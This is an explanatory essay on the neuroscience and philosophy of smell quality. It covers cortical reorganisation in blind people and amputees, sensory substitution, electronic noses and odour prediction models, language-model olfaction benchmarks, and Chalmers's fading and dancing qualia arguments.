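In people born blind or blinded early, reading Braille activates the visual cortex, whereas in sighted people touch tends to reduce its activity. To test whether this activity contributes to reading Braille, Leonardo Cohen and others used transcranial magnetic stimulation in 1997. In this technique, a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces a current in the cortex beneath. Early-blind readers made more mistakes in Braille when the coil was over the visual cortex. Hurley and Noë recount that some of them reported missing dots, extra dots or dots that made no sense. Sighted people doing touch tasks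 noticed no such effects.

Other evidence supports this. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes an expert Braille reader, blind since birth, who could no longer read Braille at all after a stroke damaged the visual cortex on both sides. *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming* (Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout, 2007) reports that repeated magnetic pulses to the visual cortex increased blind readers' errors but pulses to the touch cortex did not. Reading Braille very likely requires the touch cortex, so the pulses there may have been too weak or slightly off target.

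The age at which a person goes blind seems to matter. Cohen and others found no Braille activity in the visual cortex of people who had gone blind after about the age of 14, and magnetic pulses there did not disturb their reading. Activity in the visual cortex is also not always useful. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, tested a man with very poor sight who reads both large print and Braille. Parts of his visual cortex responded to Braille under his finger, but he did not need them to tell the characters apart.

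These experiments show whether blind readers need their visual cortex, but not what its activity feels like. The best evidence on that comes from people who felt a touch when the coil was the only stimulus. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006) stimulated the visual cortex of blind people who had learned to use a tongue display, a small grid of electrodes that turns an image into a pattern of tingling on the tongue. These people felt something touch the tongue, and the location of the touch depended on the position of the coil. None of the sighted controls felt this, although they had trained blindfolded and performed just as well with the device.

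*TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007), by Ptito and others, reported the same effect in blind Braille readers. Some of them felt touches on their fingers, again in places that varied with the position of the coil. Sighted people saw flashes of light and felt nothing in their fingers.

Both studies changed brain activity directly, with no object touching the skin, and recorded what participants said they experienced. The controls in the tongue study had learned the same associations between tongue and picture as the blind users, so learning the task was not enough to produce sensations of touch. Blindness, or the connections that develop with it, must have contributed.

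This is usually read as deference, including by Kupers and colleagues. But a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex also excites the areas connected to it, and Ptito's team suggested that in early-blind people a chain of connections links it with the touch cortex. If so, the pulse may have activated the touch cortex indirectly. This would be dominance if the touch cortex then produced the feeling of touch that its activity always produces. To distinguish dominance from deference, researchers could temporarily suppress the finger area of the touch cortex, then stimulate the visual cortex and see whether people still feel the touches.

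When touch activates the visual cortex, it sometimes seems to produce a visual experience. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* describes 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people who trained for three months to recognise shapes pressed onto the skin. Seven of the blind people said, without being asked, that they saw flashes of light matching the touches. The other 11 and all the sighted people reported nothing visual. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed a response over the visual cortex in the seven who reported flashes, but in none of the other blind participants.

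Here the stimulus was a touch, and people reported a partly visual experience. The match between the flashes and the recordings makes it unlikely that the seven people reported flashes only because they hoped to see them, though this is a correlation in a small group. A man who had suddenly gone blind also saw flashes straight ahead of him when he heard certain noises. The response over his visual cortex began within 80 milliseconds of the noise, too early for him to have heard it and then imagined a light. A magnetic pulse over his visual cortex produced flashes in the same place.

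### A touch on the chest felt in the missing hand

The clearest reports of dominance come from amputees. After an amputation at the shoulder, the nerves that served the hand survive but no longer reach any muscle or skin. Todd Kuiken developed an operation that moves them into chest muscles, so that the person can control an artificial arm by trying to move the missing one. Some of the touch fibres also grew into the chest skin.

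In 2007 Kuiken and others reported that when an experimenter touched the new area of chest skin, two such patients felt a touch on the missing hand, often on a particular finger or part of the palm. They could also feel warmth, cold and pricking there.

In terms of Hurley and Noë's example, the source of the signal had changed from the hand to the chest, while the nerve and presumably its destination in the cortex had stayed the same. The quality also stayed the same, at least in its location. Patients still felt the touch in the hand, even though they could see the experimenter touching their chest. If the cortex readily took its qualities from whatever part of the body supplied it, one would expect them to feel the touch in the chest.

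This is limited evidence about other qualities, because a touch on the hand and a touch on the chest are both touches, and the fibres that grew into the chest may have connected to skin receptors much like their old ones. The patients also had little reason to relearn. They welcomed feeling a hand again, and people don't use chest skin under clothing to explore the world, so Hurley and Noë could say that their conditions for deference did not hold. In a better test, the person would use the area as chest skin for some months, for example to find and recognise objects pressed against it, and then report where they felt them.

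Setting these cases side by side gives some support to the guess about age.

| Case | When the input changed | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic pulses to a Braille reader's visual cortex | early in life | touch |
| Words heard by a synaesthete | as early as they can remember | sound and colour |
| Sounds heard after sudden blindness | later in life | sound and flashes of light |
| Touch on the chest after nerve transfer | adulthood | touch on the missing hand |

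Apart from synaesthesia, deference seems to occur when the change comes early, and dominance when it comes late. One reason may be that someone blind from birth has never seen anything, so their visual cortex had no visual quality to lose. It is called "visual" only by comparison with other people's brains. Deference in that case means that the area acquires its first quality rather than replacing an earlier one.

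The coffee drinker with swapped receptors is an adult with a lifetime of smelling, and in this respect is more like Kuiken's patients than the newborn ferrets. This suggests that coffee would keep smelling of lavender for a long time. Two patients with a rather different injury are weak evidence for a prediction about smell, but the available evidence from adults supports it.

### Seeing with the skin or the ears

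The signals can also change without any change to the nerves. Sensory substitution devices deliver information from one sense through another. In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to a grid of vibrating pins that reproduced its image on a blind person's back. At first people felt only the vibrations. With practice, sometimes within minutes, they began to describe objects at a distance in front of them, with one partly hiding another. This happened only if they moved the camera themselves. If it stayed still or someone else held it, they continued to feel patterns on their backs.

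Hurley and Noë regard this as a second kind of deference. The skin still sends its signals to the touch cortex, but those signals now change with movement as visual signals do. Things appear larger as the person approaches them and slide to the right as the person turns left. On their theory, this is why the experience becomes like seeing, without needing the eyes or the visual cortex. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* describes a bolder idea Hurley took up later, that the mechanisms of experience may extend beyond the skull.

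Some users of The vOICe, a device that turns images into sound, report actually seeing. The device scans each picture from left to right about once a second, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points a louder sound. In 2010, Jamie Ward and the device's inventor, Peter Meijer, interviewed two long-term users who had become blind after years of sight. Both described detailed visual experiences that had appeared within months of heavy use and continued to develop for years. Ordinary sounds could also trigger these experiences, an effect Ward and Meijer compared with synaesthesia.

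Block and another philosopher, Jesse Prinz, have offered less dramatic explanations. Block argued that users of Bach-y-Rita's device still feel touch, and use it to perceive where things are. A person tapping a kerb with a cane similarly learns about something a metre away without seeing it. Prinz suggested that users quickly infer things about distant objects from what they feel, or form mental images of the objects.

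Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray proposed in 2012 that using such a device is more like reading. A fluent reader looks at ink and grasps a word at once, perhaps hearing it in the mind, but sight has not turned into hearing. Reading is a learned skill that uses vision to reach spoken language, which the person already had. A practised user of The vOICe might similarly go straight from the sound to the shape of a chair, and still hear the sound if they paid attention to it. The comparison also suggests that users will differ greatly, since people differ in how well they read and how vividly they imagine what they read about.

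We cannot tell from the visual reports which of these accounts is right. If the two users did see, it could be because sound had come to change with movement as sight does, as Hurley and Noë would say (deference). Or sound could have been activating the visual cortex, which then produced the same visual qualities as always (dominance). On either account, the person would say "I see it". Ward and Meijer thought that the experiences probably drew on memories of sight, which favours dominance or Prinz's imagery account.

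People blind from birth have no such memories to draw on. If they described the device as giving them an experience quite unlike touch or hearing, that would support Hurley and Noë. But they could not say whether it was like seeing, because they have never seen. People who have seen could make the comparison, but they can also imagine seeing. This is another form of the coffee drinker's difficulty with memory, and it is one reason why these studies have settled little in more than fifty years.

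### Goggles that reverse left and right

Experiments with goggles that swap left and right raise the same difficulty within a single sense. In 1962 James Taylor described a man who wore a pair for a long time while practising everyday activities. Bit by bit, things on the left came to look as if they were on the left again. After many bicycle rides, buildings looked the right way round, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed. Once he had practised reading, the writing looked normal too.

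Charles Harris thought that the sense of where one's limbs are adapts while vision stays the same, so that the right hand comes to feel as if it is on the left, where it appears to be. In his view, the reversed scene seems normal only because the person has got used to it, much as mirror writing looks normal to someone who practises it.

Hurley and Noë reply that Harris must assume two illusions that cancel out. The right hand must really look and feel leftward, while seeming to the person to look and feel rightward. If the person behaves perfectly and notices nothing wrong, Hurley and Noë's theory predicts that the experience does not differ in quality from ordinary sight. They say the theory has support elsewhere, but admit that this prediction would be hard to check directly.

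The same puzzle arises for the coffee drinker with swapped receptors, and Taylor's observation suggests a test that relies less on memory. If people adapt bit by bit, with each change tied to a particular kind of practice, then for a time some things will have changed and others will not, and the person can compare them side by side. Someone relearning coffee but not toast might find, for a few weeks, that the two no longer smelled alike.

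### Has the cortex reorganised at all?

In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued that many famous cases have been wrongly described as reorganisation. They accept that blind people and amputees show unusual brain activity, but think it comes from existing connections that grow stronger or become easier to detect once the main input has gone. On their account, a brain area cannot take on a function unrelated to its original one, even early in life.

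Part of their case concerns how researchers map the cortex. Suppose a patch of cortex responds with a strength of 10 to a touch on the hand and 3 to a touch on the lip (invented numbers). If researchers label each patch by its largest response, they will label this one "hand". After an amputation, the hand provides no input, so the largest response is the 3 from the lip, and they will label the patch "lip". The new label makes it look as if the lip has taken over the hand's area, even though the patch's response to the lip has not changed.

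Later work on amputees supports them. In a 2025 study, Hunter Schone, Makin and others scanned the brains of three people before and after a planned arm amputation. When the people tried to move their missing fingers, activity in the hand area looked much as it had before the amputation, even after five years in one case. The lip area had not spread into the hand area.

This undermines Hurley and Noë's main example of dominance. If signals from the face do not invade the hand area, something else must cause people to feel a stroke on the cheek in a missing hand. In a 2023 study by Elena Amoruso, Makin and others, the setting and people's expectations also influenced reports of this feeling. The same objection does not apply to the two nerve-transfer patients, because surgeons moved their nerves. A hand area that survives amputation intact also fits their cases, because they would need one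 to feel a hand when someone touches the chest.

Existing connections could explain some of the findings in blind people too. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* describes sighted adults who wore blindfolds for five days. By the end, touch activated their visual cortex, but a day after they removed the blindfolds, it no longer did. New long-distance fibres could not grow and disappear so quickly, so touch must already have had a route to the visual cortex. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind* treats both new connections and the unmasking of old ones as possible in people who have been blind for much longer.

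Some researchers think that Makin and Krakauer go too far. In people blind from an early age, magnetic pulses to the visual cortex interfere with memory for words as well as with Braille, and they have no such effect in sighted people. Locating a dot under a finger has something in common with locating one by sight, but remembering a word does not. In 2024, Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Marina Bedny argued from such findings that developing cortex can take on a wide range of functions. The ferrets also gained a connection that ordinary ferrets lack, although it grew after surgery and the hearing cortex may already have been suited to the work. Pallas Lab notes that the circuits in different areas of cortex are very similar, which would make it easier for one area to handle another's input without changing what it does.

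This dispute is about function, and it bears less directly on quality than it may seem to. If touch has always had a weak route into everyone's visual cortex, the blind readers' visual cortex did not have to take on a new function. But they still felt touches when the coil was over an area where stimulation makes sighted people see flashes. Either the same area can produce different qualities in different people, or the touches came from the touch cortex. Makin and Krakauer's argument makes the second explanation more plausible, because that explanation depends on connections between the two areas, but it does not rule out the first.

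### What is known about smell

The closest equivalent to blindness from birth is congenital anosmia, a rare condition in which a person has never been able to smell. If another sense had taken over such a person's piriform cortex, researchers could stimulate that area and ask what the person felt. A touch or a taste would suggest deference. A sensation that the person could not match to any sense they had might be a smell, and would suggest that the piriform cortex has a quality of its own that does not depend on odorants or learning.

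Nobody seems to have shown whether another sense takes over the piriform cortex in people who have never smelled anything, or what activity there is like for them. Existing studies are mostly brain scans, which measure structure or activity at rest. Moa Peter, Johan Lundström and others found in 2020 that people with congenital anosmia had an altered orbitofrontal cortex but a piriform cortex of ordinary shape and size. In 2021 they reported that activity in different olfactory areas was also correlated to a normal degree. By contrast, the primary visual cortex of blind people can be up to a quarter smaller than usual. The piriform cortex may depend less on its main sense than the visual cortex does, perhaps because breathing, taste and touch inside the nose also affect it.

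There is slightly more evidence in the other direction. According to *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, odours activate the visual cortex of blind people, as sounds and touches do. The people in that study had never seen, so they could not have been picturing what they touched, and such people would be equally unable to picture what they smell. If activity in the visual cortex takes on the quality of whichever sense drives it, then magnetic pulses there should occasionally make a blind person smell something, most likely someone who relies heavily on smell, such as a perfumer or a wine taster. The published reports mention touches on the fingers and tongue, but no smells.

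## What artificial noses and odour models reproduce

Unusual signals reached living cortex in the rewired ferrets and the blind readers. Engineers have built devices that sort odours without receptor proteins, nerve fibres or cortex, and some computer models predict how a molecule smells from its structure or even its name. If a machine reproduces some feature of smell, that feature does not depend on the biological parts the machine lacks.

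### How an electronic nose works

The usual definition of an electronic nose comes from Julian Gardner and Philip Bartlett. As *Odour Profiling for Animal Management and Behavioural Manipulation* quotes it, the instrument has an array of chemical sensors "with partial specificity" and a pattern-recognition system. Partial specificity means each sensor responds to many gases, but to some more than others. One common sensor is a metal-oxide film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. Another is a quartz crystal that vibrates slightly more slowly as molecules settle on it.

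Most artificial noses have between a handful and a few dozen sensors. EurekAlert!'s *The electronic nose* shows one with 16 gas-sensitive materials. Air passes over the sensors, each sensor gives a number, and the list of numbers is the sample's response vector. A classifier, a program trained on labelled samples, then assigns the vector to one of the odours in those samples.

Suppose a device has three sensors, and its training samples averaged (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) for coffee and (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) for orange (invented numbers). A new sample gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). Its straight-line distance is 0.14 from coffee and 0.85 from orange, so the simplest kind of classifier labels it "coffee". If a cup of tea then gives (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the device labels it "coffee" too, because tea is 0.30 from coffee and 0.71 from orange. An engineer can add a rule that rejects samples too far from every known odour,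 but the device cannot label tea correctly until someone trains it on examples of tea.

### Where the comparison with a real nose holds

*Miniaturized Electronic Noses for Food Quality and Safety* compares these devices with the biological pathway, and the early steps do correspond fairly well.

| Step | Nose and brain | Electronic nose |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting molecules | nearly 400 receptor types on millions of cells | a handful to dozens of sensors |
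| Keeping signals separate | fibres from cells with the same receptor meet in a glomerulus | each sensor has its own channel |
| Allowing for strength | inhibitory cells in the bulb offset strong input | software rescales the response vector |
| Recognising the pattern | piriform cortex and later areas | classifier |
| Valuing the odour | areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, depending on hunger and past experience | usually none |
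| Experiencing the odour | the smell of coffee | none known |

Both systems use a combinatorial code, so the coffee drinker's receptor swap can be reproduced in an electronic nose. If an engineer exchanges the first and third sensors, coffee produces the pattern (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), which is 0.14 from the stored pattern for orange, and the device labels it "orange". Retraining on new samples corrects the labels. Whether coffee smelled as it used to was a further question for the coffee drinker, but nothing in the device's performance corresponds to it.

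The sensors also respond to different chemicals from the receptors in a nose. Metal-oxide sensors can detect hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which have no smell, so a device may separate two samples of air that are both odourless to people. It may also confuse two odours that people find quite different. *Can Sensors Really Learn to Smell?* (Dam, 2026) reports on a review that proposes designing sensing materials to distinguish the larger molecules that carry odours, instead of relying mainly on the classifier. That might bring the sensors' range closer to that of a nose. This difference does not matter for many uses, such as checking food for spoilage or breath for signs of disease, two of the applications in *Adaptive E-Nose*, because the device only has to classify samples correctly.

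An international standard cited in *A Novel Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Method for Electronic Nose Design* defines odour as "a sensation perceived by the olfactory organ". By that definition, an electronic nose measures gases rather than odours, because only a person or an animal can detect an odour. To measure how strong a smell is, engineers therefore calibrate their devices against panels of people sniffing the same air.

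### Sending the smell of coffee over the internet

In October 2026 Chunyu Yang, Jinghua Li and others at Ohio State University and Zhejiang Laboratory in China published a system called Scentronic in *Science Advances*. It connects an electronic nose to a scent-releasing wristband or necklace worn by someone elsewhere. Gas sensors respond to an odour, a machine-learning model on a nearby computer classifies it, and the result goes to the wearable device over the internet. Agencia SINC's *Una nariz electrónica con IA permite recrear olores o sabores* mentions piezoelectric atomisers, which use vibration to turn liquid into a fine mist.

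The team trained the system on coffee, beer, red wine, orange and chocolate cake. Halfacree's *"Scentronic" Wearables Could Beam Smells Across the Internet for More Immersive Telepresence* (2026) reports that testers could identify the transmitted smell about 73 per cent of the time, and about 71 per cent when the system sent two smells together. ABC Color's *Crean una 'nariz electrónica' que transmite olores a distancia* (2026) reports 16 volunteers. If they chose from the five names, guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time for a single smell, so the copies were recognisable.

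A copy of a smell can be recognisable without matching the original. Banana-flavoured sweets smell of banana, but few people would mistake them for the fruit. A stricter test would be to give people two samples of real coffee and one copy, or the reverse, and ask them to pick the odd one out. The News International's *Scientists develop technology to send smells through phones* (2026) lists the fidelity of the scents and training the system on complex real-world mixtures among the problems still to solve.

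The message sent over the internet only selects one of the scents already stored in the receiving device. If someone filled the coffee cartridge with orange scent, the sensors, classifier and message would be unchanged, but the wearer would smell orange. A wearer with parosmia might smell sewage from the correct cartridge. The quality of the smell arises in the wearer and depends on the molecules released and on the wearer's nose and brain. The test varied the odorant and measured what people could identify, so it does not help to separate the receptor's role from that of the nerve pathway or the brain's coding.

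### Predicting a smell from a molecule

Odour models start from a molecule's chemical structure and use no sensors or air samples. Predicting smell from structure is difficult because, as *Hierarchies of smell* shows, adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to an odorant can leave its smell unchanged or remove it completely.

The best-known model is the principal odor map, which Brian Lee, Joel Mainland, Alexander Wiltschko and others published in *Science* in 2023. They trained a graph neural network to predict which of 138 labels, such as "fruity", experts had given to each of about 5,000 molecules in two perfumery databases. A graph neural network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Each atom starts with a list of numbers describing it, and at every step the network updates each atom's list using the lists of the atoms bonded to it. In acetone, for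 example, the first step brings information about the oxygen atom to the central carbon, and the second step passes it on to the two outer carbons. The network then combines the atoms' lists into a single list, which gives the molecule's position on the map, and uses it to predict the labels.

To test the model, the team had 15 trained panellists rate about 400 molecules that were not in its training data. For 53 per cent of the molecules, the model's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's ratings were.

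Predicting a panel's average odour ratings was a considerable advance, but a model can do this without matching any one person's ratings. In an invented example, five panellists rate how floral a molecule smells as 0, 1, 1, 4 and 4. The average is 2. A model that predicts 2 matches the average exactly and comes closer to it than any panellist does, although nobody gave that rating. Something like this could easily happen with beta-ionone, because people with and without a working OR5A1 receptor differ so much in their sensitivity to it.

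*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) tested a later model, MIST, on harder cases. These were "discordant" sets of three molecules, in which the molecules that are more alike chemically smell less alike. A model relying on simple chemical similarity would get all of these sets wrong, but MIST got 64.3 per cent right. It also labelled acetone "ethereal" and correctly predicted that replacing the oxygen with sulphur would make it smell sulphurous and meaty.

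Mixtures are harder to model because ingredients can suppress one another. POMMIX extends the principal odor map to mixtures. Its predictions of how similar two mixtures smell have a correlation of 0.78 with people's judgements, according to Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*. Other recent models, such as *ScentGen* (2026), describe a smell in sentences instead of choosing from fixed labels.

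Maps made by different methods also tend to agree. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* found that positions on the principal odor map could be predicted from positions in another model, DeepNose, with a correlation of 0.85. The paper interprets this as the methods converging on the same underlying dimensions of smell. That is plausible, but researchers in this field rely on the same few databases, which could also make their maps similar.

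### Does it matter that the models skip the biology?

In 2022 Barwich and the philosopher of science Elisabeth Lloyd criticised attempts to link molecules directly to odour words. They argued that these models treat smell as a black box and that none had solved the problem of odour coding. Receptors follow rules that a list of chemical features leaves out, such as how odorants in a mixture block one another. Barwich and Lloyd wanted models of the stimulus to start from what receptors do.

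The principal odor map appeared the following year, and its results for single molecules weaken the claim that such models do not work. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* provides stronger evidence against that claim. It applied the map to 16 datasets from nine species, including mice, fruit flies and mosquitoes, covering receptors, glomeruli, cortical neurons and behaviour. Although the map had been built from human descriptions, it predicted all of these better than standard chemical measures did.

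Insects and mammals evolved their senses of smell independently, so shared receptors cannot explain the map's success. The study's explanation is that living things produce odorants through chains of chemical reactions, and molecules a few reactions apart tend to come from the same sources. Ripening fruit, for example, gives off a family of related molecules. Species with different receptors would all benefit from treating such molecules as similar. If this is right, a model can find regularities that animals' senses of smell evolved to use, even if it doesn't simulate the biology of smell.

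An odour model whose only input is a molecule predicts the same smell for everyone. It cannot predict that beta-ionone will smell floral to one person and sour to another, or that coffee can smell of sewage to someone after an infection, because the molecules are the same in each case. More training data would not fix this, because the model would need information about the person's receptors, nerve pathways or history.

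Some researchers start from the receptors. *Decoding Smell from Receptor Structure* describes smeLLMap, a model that arranges receptors on a map and represents each odorant by the set of receptors that respond to it. The model placed heptanal and octanal, which differ by one carbon atom, close together and octanal and carvone far apart, although it had no chemical description of any of them. This example shows that the model recovers chemical similarity, which is a weaker result than predicting how people experience the odours. Such a model could in principle be adjusted for an individual by removing the receptors that do not work in that person.

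### Language models that have never smelled anything

A large language model learns mainly from text, so any information it has about smells comes from what people have written about them. In *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (April 2026), Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues tested how well a model can judge odour similarity from such information. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the names of two odorants at a time and had it rate their similarity from 0 to 1. The 160 odorants made 12,720 pairs.

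Distances derived from the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with those derived from human ratings in the 1985 atlas of odour profiles. This is well above chance, but one set of distances accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. Among the other models tested, larger ones agreed better with the human data.

In November the same team had the model describe each odorant in writing and calculated how similar the descriptions were (Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues, 2026, *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions*). The correlation with the human data was 0.30, rising to 0.35 after they improved the instructions. They attribute the lower figure to variation in writing style, so the method partly measures how similar the prose is. The descriptions were sensible. For example, the model compared isovaleric acid to ripe cheese and sweaty socks, as a perfumery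 catalogue might.

These results probably underestimate what current models can do. Makri and colleagues tested 21 configurations of larger models on 1,010 questions about smell, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 per cent. Given a list of an odour's molecules and four possible sources, such as coffee or mango, three configurations chose the right source 80 per cent of the time. The models' ratings of how pleasant a single odorant smells had a correlation of about 0.60 with human ratings at best. Models released since then may do better.

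The models did worst at judging how similar two mixtures smell. They had to put each pair into one of four categories, from strongly similar to strongly dissimilar, and the best score was 35 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. The best correlation with human ratings was about 0.35, less than half of what POMMIX achieves. Makri and colleagues traced the errors to the models' reliance on shared molecules as a shortcut for judging similarity. When two similar-smelling mixtures shared many molecules, the models were right about 85 per cent of the time, but when the mixtures shared few, accuracy fell almost to zero. Ravia's metamers, which smell the same but have no ingredients in common, are the extreme case of similarity that this shortcut cannot detect.

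The models also scored about seven percentage points higher on average when the questions named a molecule than when they gave its structure in a standard chemical notation. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on associations between words. The gap was much smaller for some of the strongest models (2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5). Those models may be reasoning about structure, or they may be better at working out the name from the notation.

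Some researchers now use language models in place of human panels. *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* (2026) combines the chemical composition of natural odour sources with descriptions written by a language model, because human descriptions of complex mixtures are scarce. The study uses natural sources partly because people often write about them. This is a sensible way to get more data, as long as researchers check the results against human judgements, as this study does. Otherwise a model could learn what people usually write about jasmine and miss how a particular jasmine extract smells.

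### What a matching map shows

Odour models and language models can recover many relations between smells without biological receptors. A system that has never been exposed to lemon, orange or fish can place lemon near orange and far from fish. These relations must therefore be present, at least in part, in molecular structures and in what people write.

But the machines learned these relations between smells from people who could smell. Perfumers sniffed the molecules in the databases and chose the labels, and the text used to train language models includes centuries of descriptions of smells. The machines' success therefore does not show that the relations could have arisen without anyone smelling anything.

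In a similar case from colour vision, Gloria Marmor reported in 1978 that people blind from birth judged the similarity of colour words much as sighted people did, placing orange between red and yellow. They had learned the arrangement from language, without seeing the colours. Agreement in similarity judgements is therefore weak evidence of experience when the judgements could have come from words alone.

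Harada and colleagues point out that a map calculated from pairwise similarities gives only relative positions, because shifting or rotating the whole map leaves every distance the same. This is no problem for quality-space theory, but someone who thinks qualities are intrinsic will say that the map leaves them out.

The models have so far reproduced people's ratings and descriptions of odours, but even quality-space theory requires a match in just-noticeable differences, since Young and colleagues build their space from the differences a person can just notice when smelling. Cormiea and Fischer's experiment with brown sugar and black pepper showed that how people describe odours can differ from how well they tell them apart. A language model given only the names of odours cannot take a discrimination test, but an electronic nose can, so researchers could build a map from the smallest differences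 it detects and compare that map with a person's.

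## Whether copying the code would copy the experience

If researchers made this comparison and the two maps matched exactly, then on quality-space theory coffee would have the same position among the device's odours as among the person's. But the device might still experience no smells, in which case its map would show only which differences between odours it can detect.

The argument for coding and association concerns which quality an experience has, and leaves open whether there is any experience. Its third premise, that a difference in quality requires a difference in the brain, assumes that there are experiences to compare. The evidence has the same limit, because researchers gathered it from people and animals they assumed to experience smells. The code could therefore determine which smell someone experiences without being enough to produce an experience.

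Functionalism is the theory that a state is mental because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Kind (2026) describes two objections to it in *Qualia*. Two people might be in the same functional state but have experiences with different qualities (inverted qualia), or a system might be in that state and have no experience (absent qualia). The philosopher Ned Block's example of absent qualia is a robot that millions of people operate by radio, each doing the job of one neuron. If someone held coffee under its nose, the robot would say the right things, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that it would smell anything.

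Some functionalists specify when a system has any experience at all. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that it is available for thought, choice and speech. An electronic nose connected only to an alarm would not meet this condition, however good its code. Young and Keller (2015) report in *Olfactory Consciousness across Disciplines* that Young had argued that the theory fails to explain conscious smells, and that Bernard Baars has defended it.

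### Three kinds of copy

An artificial nose could send signals to a living brain through electrodes on the olfactory bulb. If it excited the glomeruli in the same pattern and order as real coffee does, the coding view predicts that the person would smell coffee, even without the odorant or the receptors. Any other pattern would put the person in the same position as the coffee drinker with swapped receptors. The person would almost certainly smell something, since people already report smells when surgeons stimulate the bulb. But this would do little to decide between the theories below, because a living brain can smell according to all of them, and they differ on what could take its place.

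A chip could instead take over part of the pathway, such as the piriform cortex. On the coding view, coffee would smell the same if the chip turned the bulb's signals into the same output as the tissue it replaced. But the chip would also have to learn. If it only reproduced the connections present on the day of surgery, coffee might smell as usual, but lychee might never come to smell sweeter, however often the person had it with sugar.

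The coding view predicts that coffee would smell the same to a wholly artificial system as to a person if the system has experiences and coffee has the same relations to its other odours and associations as it has for the person. Whether the system has experiences needs a separate argument. The best-known one starts from a partial replacement and extends it one cell at a time.

### Replacing the pathway cell by cell

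Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's organisation is the number of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which the current states and inputs determine the next states and outputs. On his view, it does not matter what the parts are made of. For example, if a cell in the olfactory bulb fires whenever glomerulus A is active and glomerulus B is silent, a circuit of transistors can follow the same rule.

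Chalmers's own example is the colours at a basketball game, but the argument works in the same way for coffee.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of a coffee drinker's brain would smell nothing.
2. Replace one neuron in the drinker's olfactory bulb with a chip. The chip converts the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, works out how the neuron would have responded, and converts the result back.
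3. Replace the neuron next to it and connect the two chips directly. Continue through the bulb, the piriform cortex and the rest of the brain.
4. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the drinker goes on saying that the coffee smells strong and slightly burnt.
5. If the finished copy smells nothing, the smell must disappear at some point, either suddenly or gradually.
6. If it disappears suddenly, a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, makes the difference between a rich smell and none. No known fundamental law of nature has a break like that.
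7. If it fades, then at some stage the drinker has only a faint, blurred smell but sincerely judges it to be strong and detailed. Nothing is wrong with the drinker's reasoning, yet the drinker is badly mistaken about their own experience.
8. Both outcomes are implausible, so the copy probably would smell the coffee.

The replacement could stop once the whole smell pathway was silicon, leaving the drinker to see, hear and think with living cells. This makes the argument somewhat stronger, because any false judgement about the smell would clearly be made by a conscious person. Chalmers concedes that false judgements are less puzzling in a system with no experience at all.

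John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the drinker knows that the experience is fading but has lost control of their behaviour. They would want to shout "I can't smell anything" but would hear their own voice praising the coffee. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported the ordinary belief that the coffee smelled good.

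The fading argument would show at most that the silicon copy smells something. Coffee might still smell of lavender to it, and a drinker whose brain was half replaced might smell something in between without being wrong about how strong or detailed the smell was. Chalmers has a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia, for this case.

Suppose that coffee and lavender are 40 just-noticeable steps apart (an invented figure), and that the replacement happens in ten equal stages. The ten changes must total at least 40 steps, so at least one stage must change the smell by four steps or more. Now imagine that a silicon copy of the tissue replaced at that stage is installed beside the living tissue, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch changes the smell by at least four steps, which a person would notice if the two smells came from two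 cups. But both circuits send the same signals onwards, so the drinker does not hesitate or say anything different. The smell could change back and forth repeatedly while the drinker sniffed attentively and noticed nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

Chalmers also imagines someone doing the experiment. The person would report that nothing had changed, and Chalmers thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the two circuits are designed to have the same effects, so the person would say the same thing even if the smell had changed. The report therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis.

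### Would the drinker notice?

The weakest step in the dancing argument is the assumption that an attentive, rational person would notice a large change in quality. Seth objected in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that people's experience can change without their experiencing the change. The smell experiments that Stevenson and Attuquayefio describe provide some evidence for this, because participants did not notice when their ratings of a blend shifted.

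Those shifts were limited, though, and happened over repeated sniffs. If a cup of coffee suddenly smelled of lavender, most people would notice. Everyday experience therefore supports Chalmers when a large, sudden change also alters the signals that reach the rest of the brain. When someone notices that the milk has gone off, the cells that compare today's smell with yesterday's receive a different input. Chalmers's switch would leave that input the same, so ordinary cases cannot show that people would notice the resulting change in quality.

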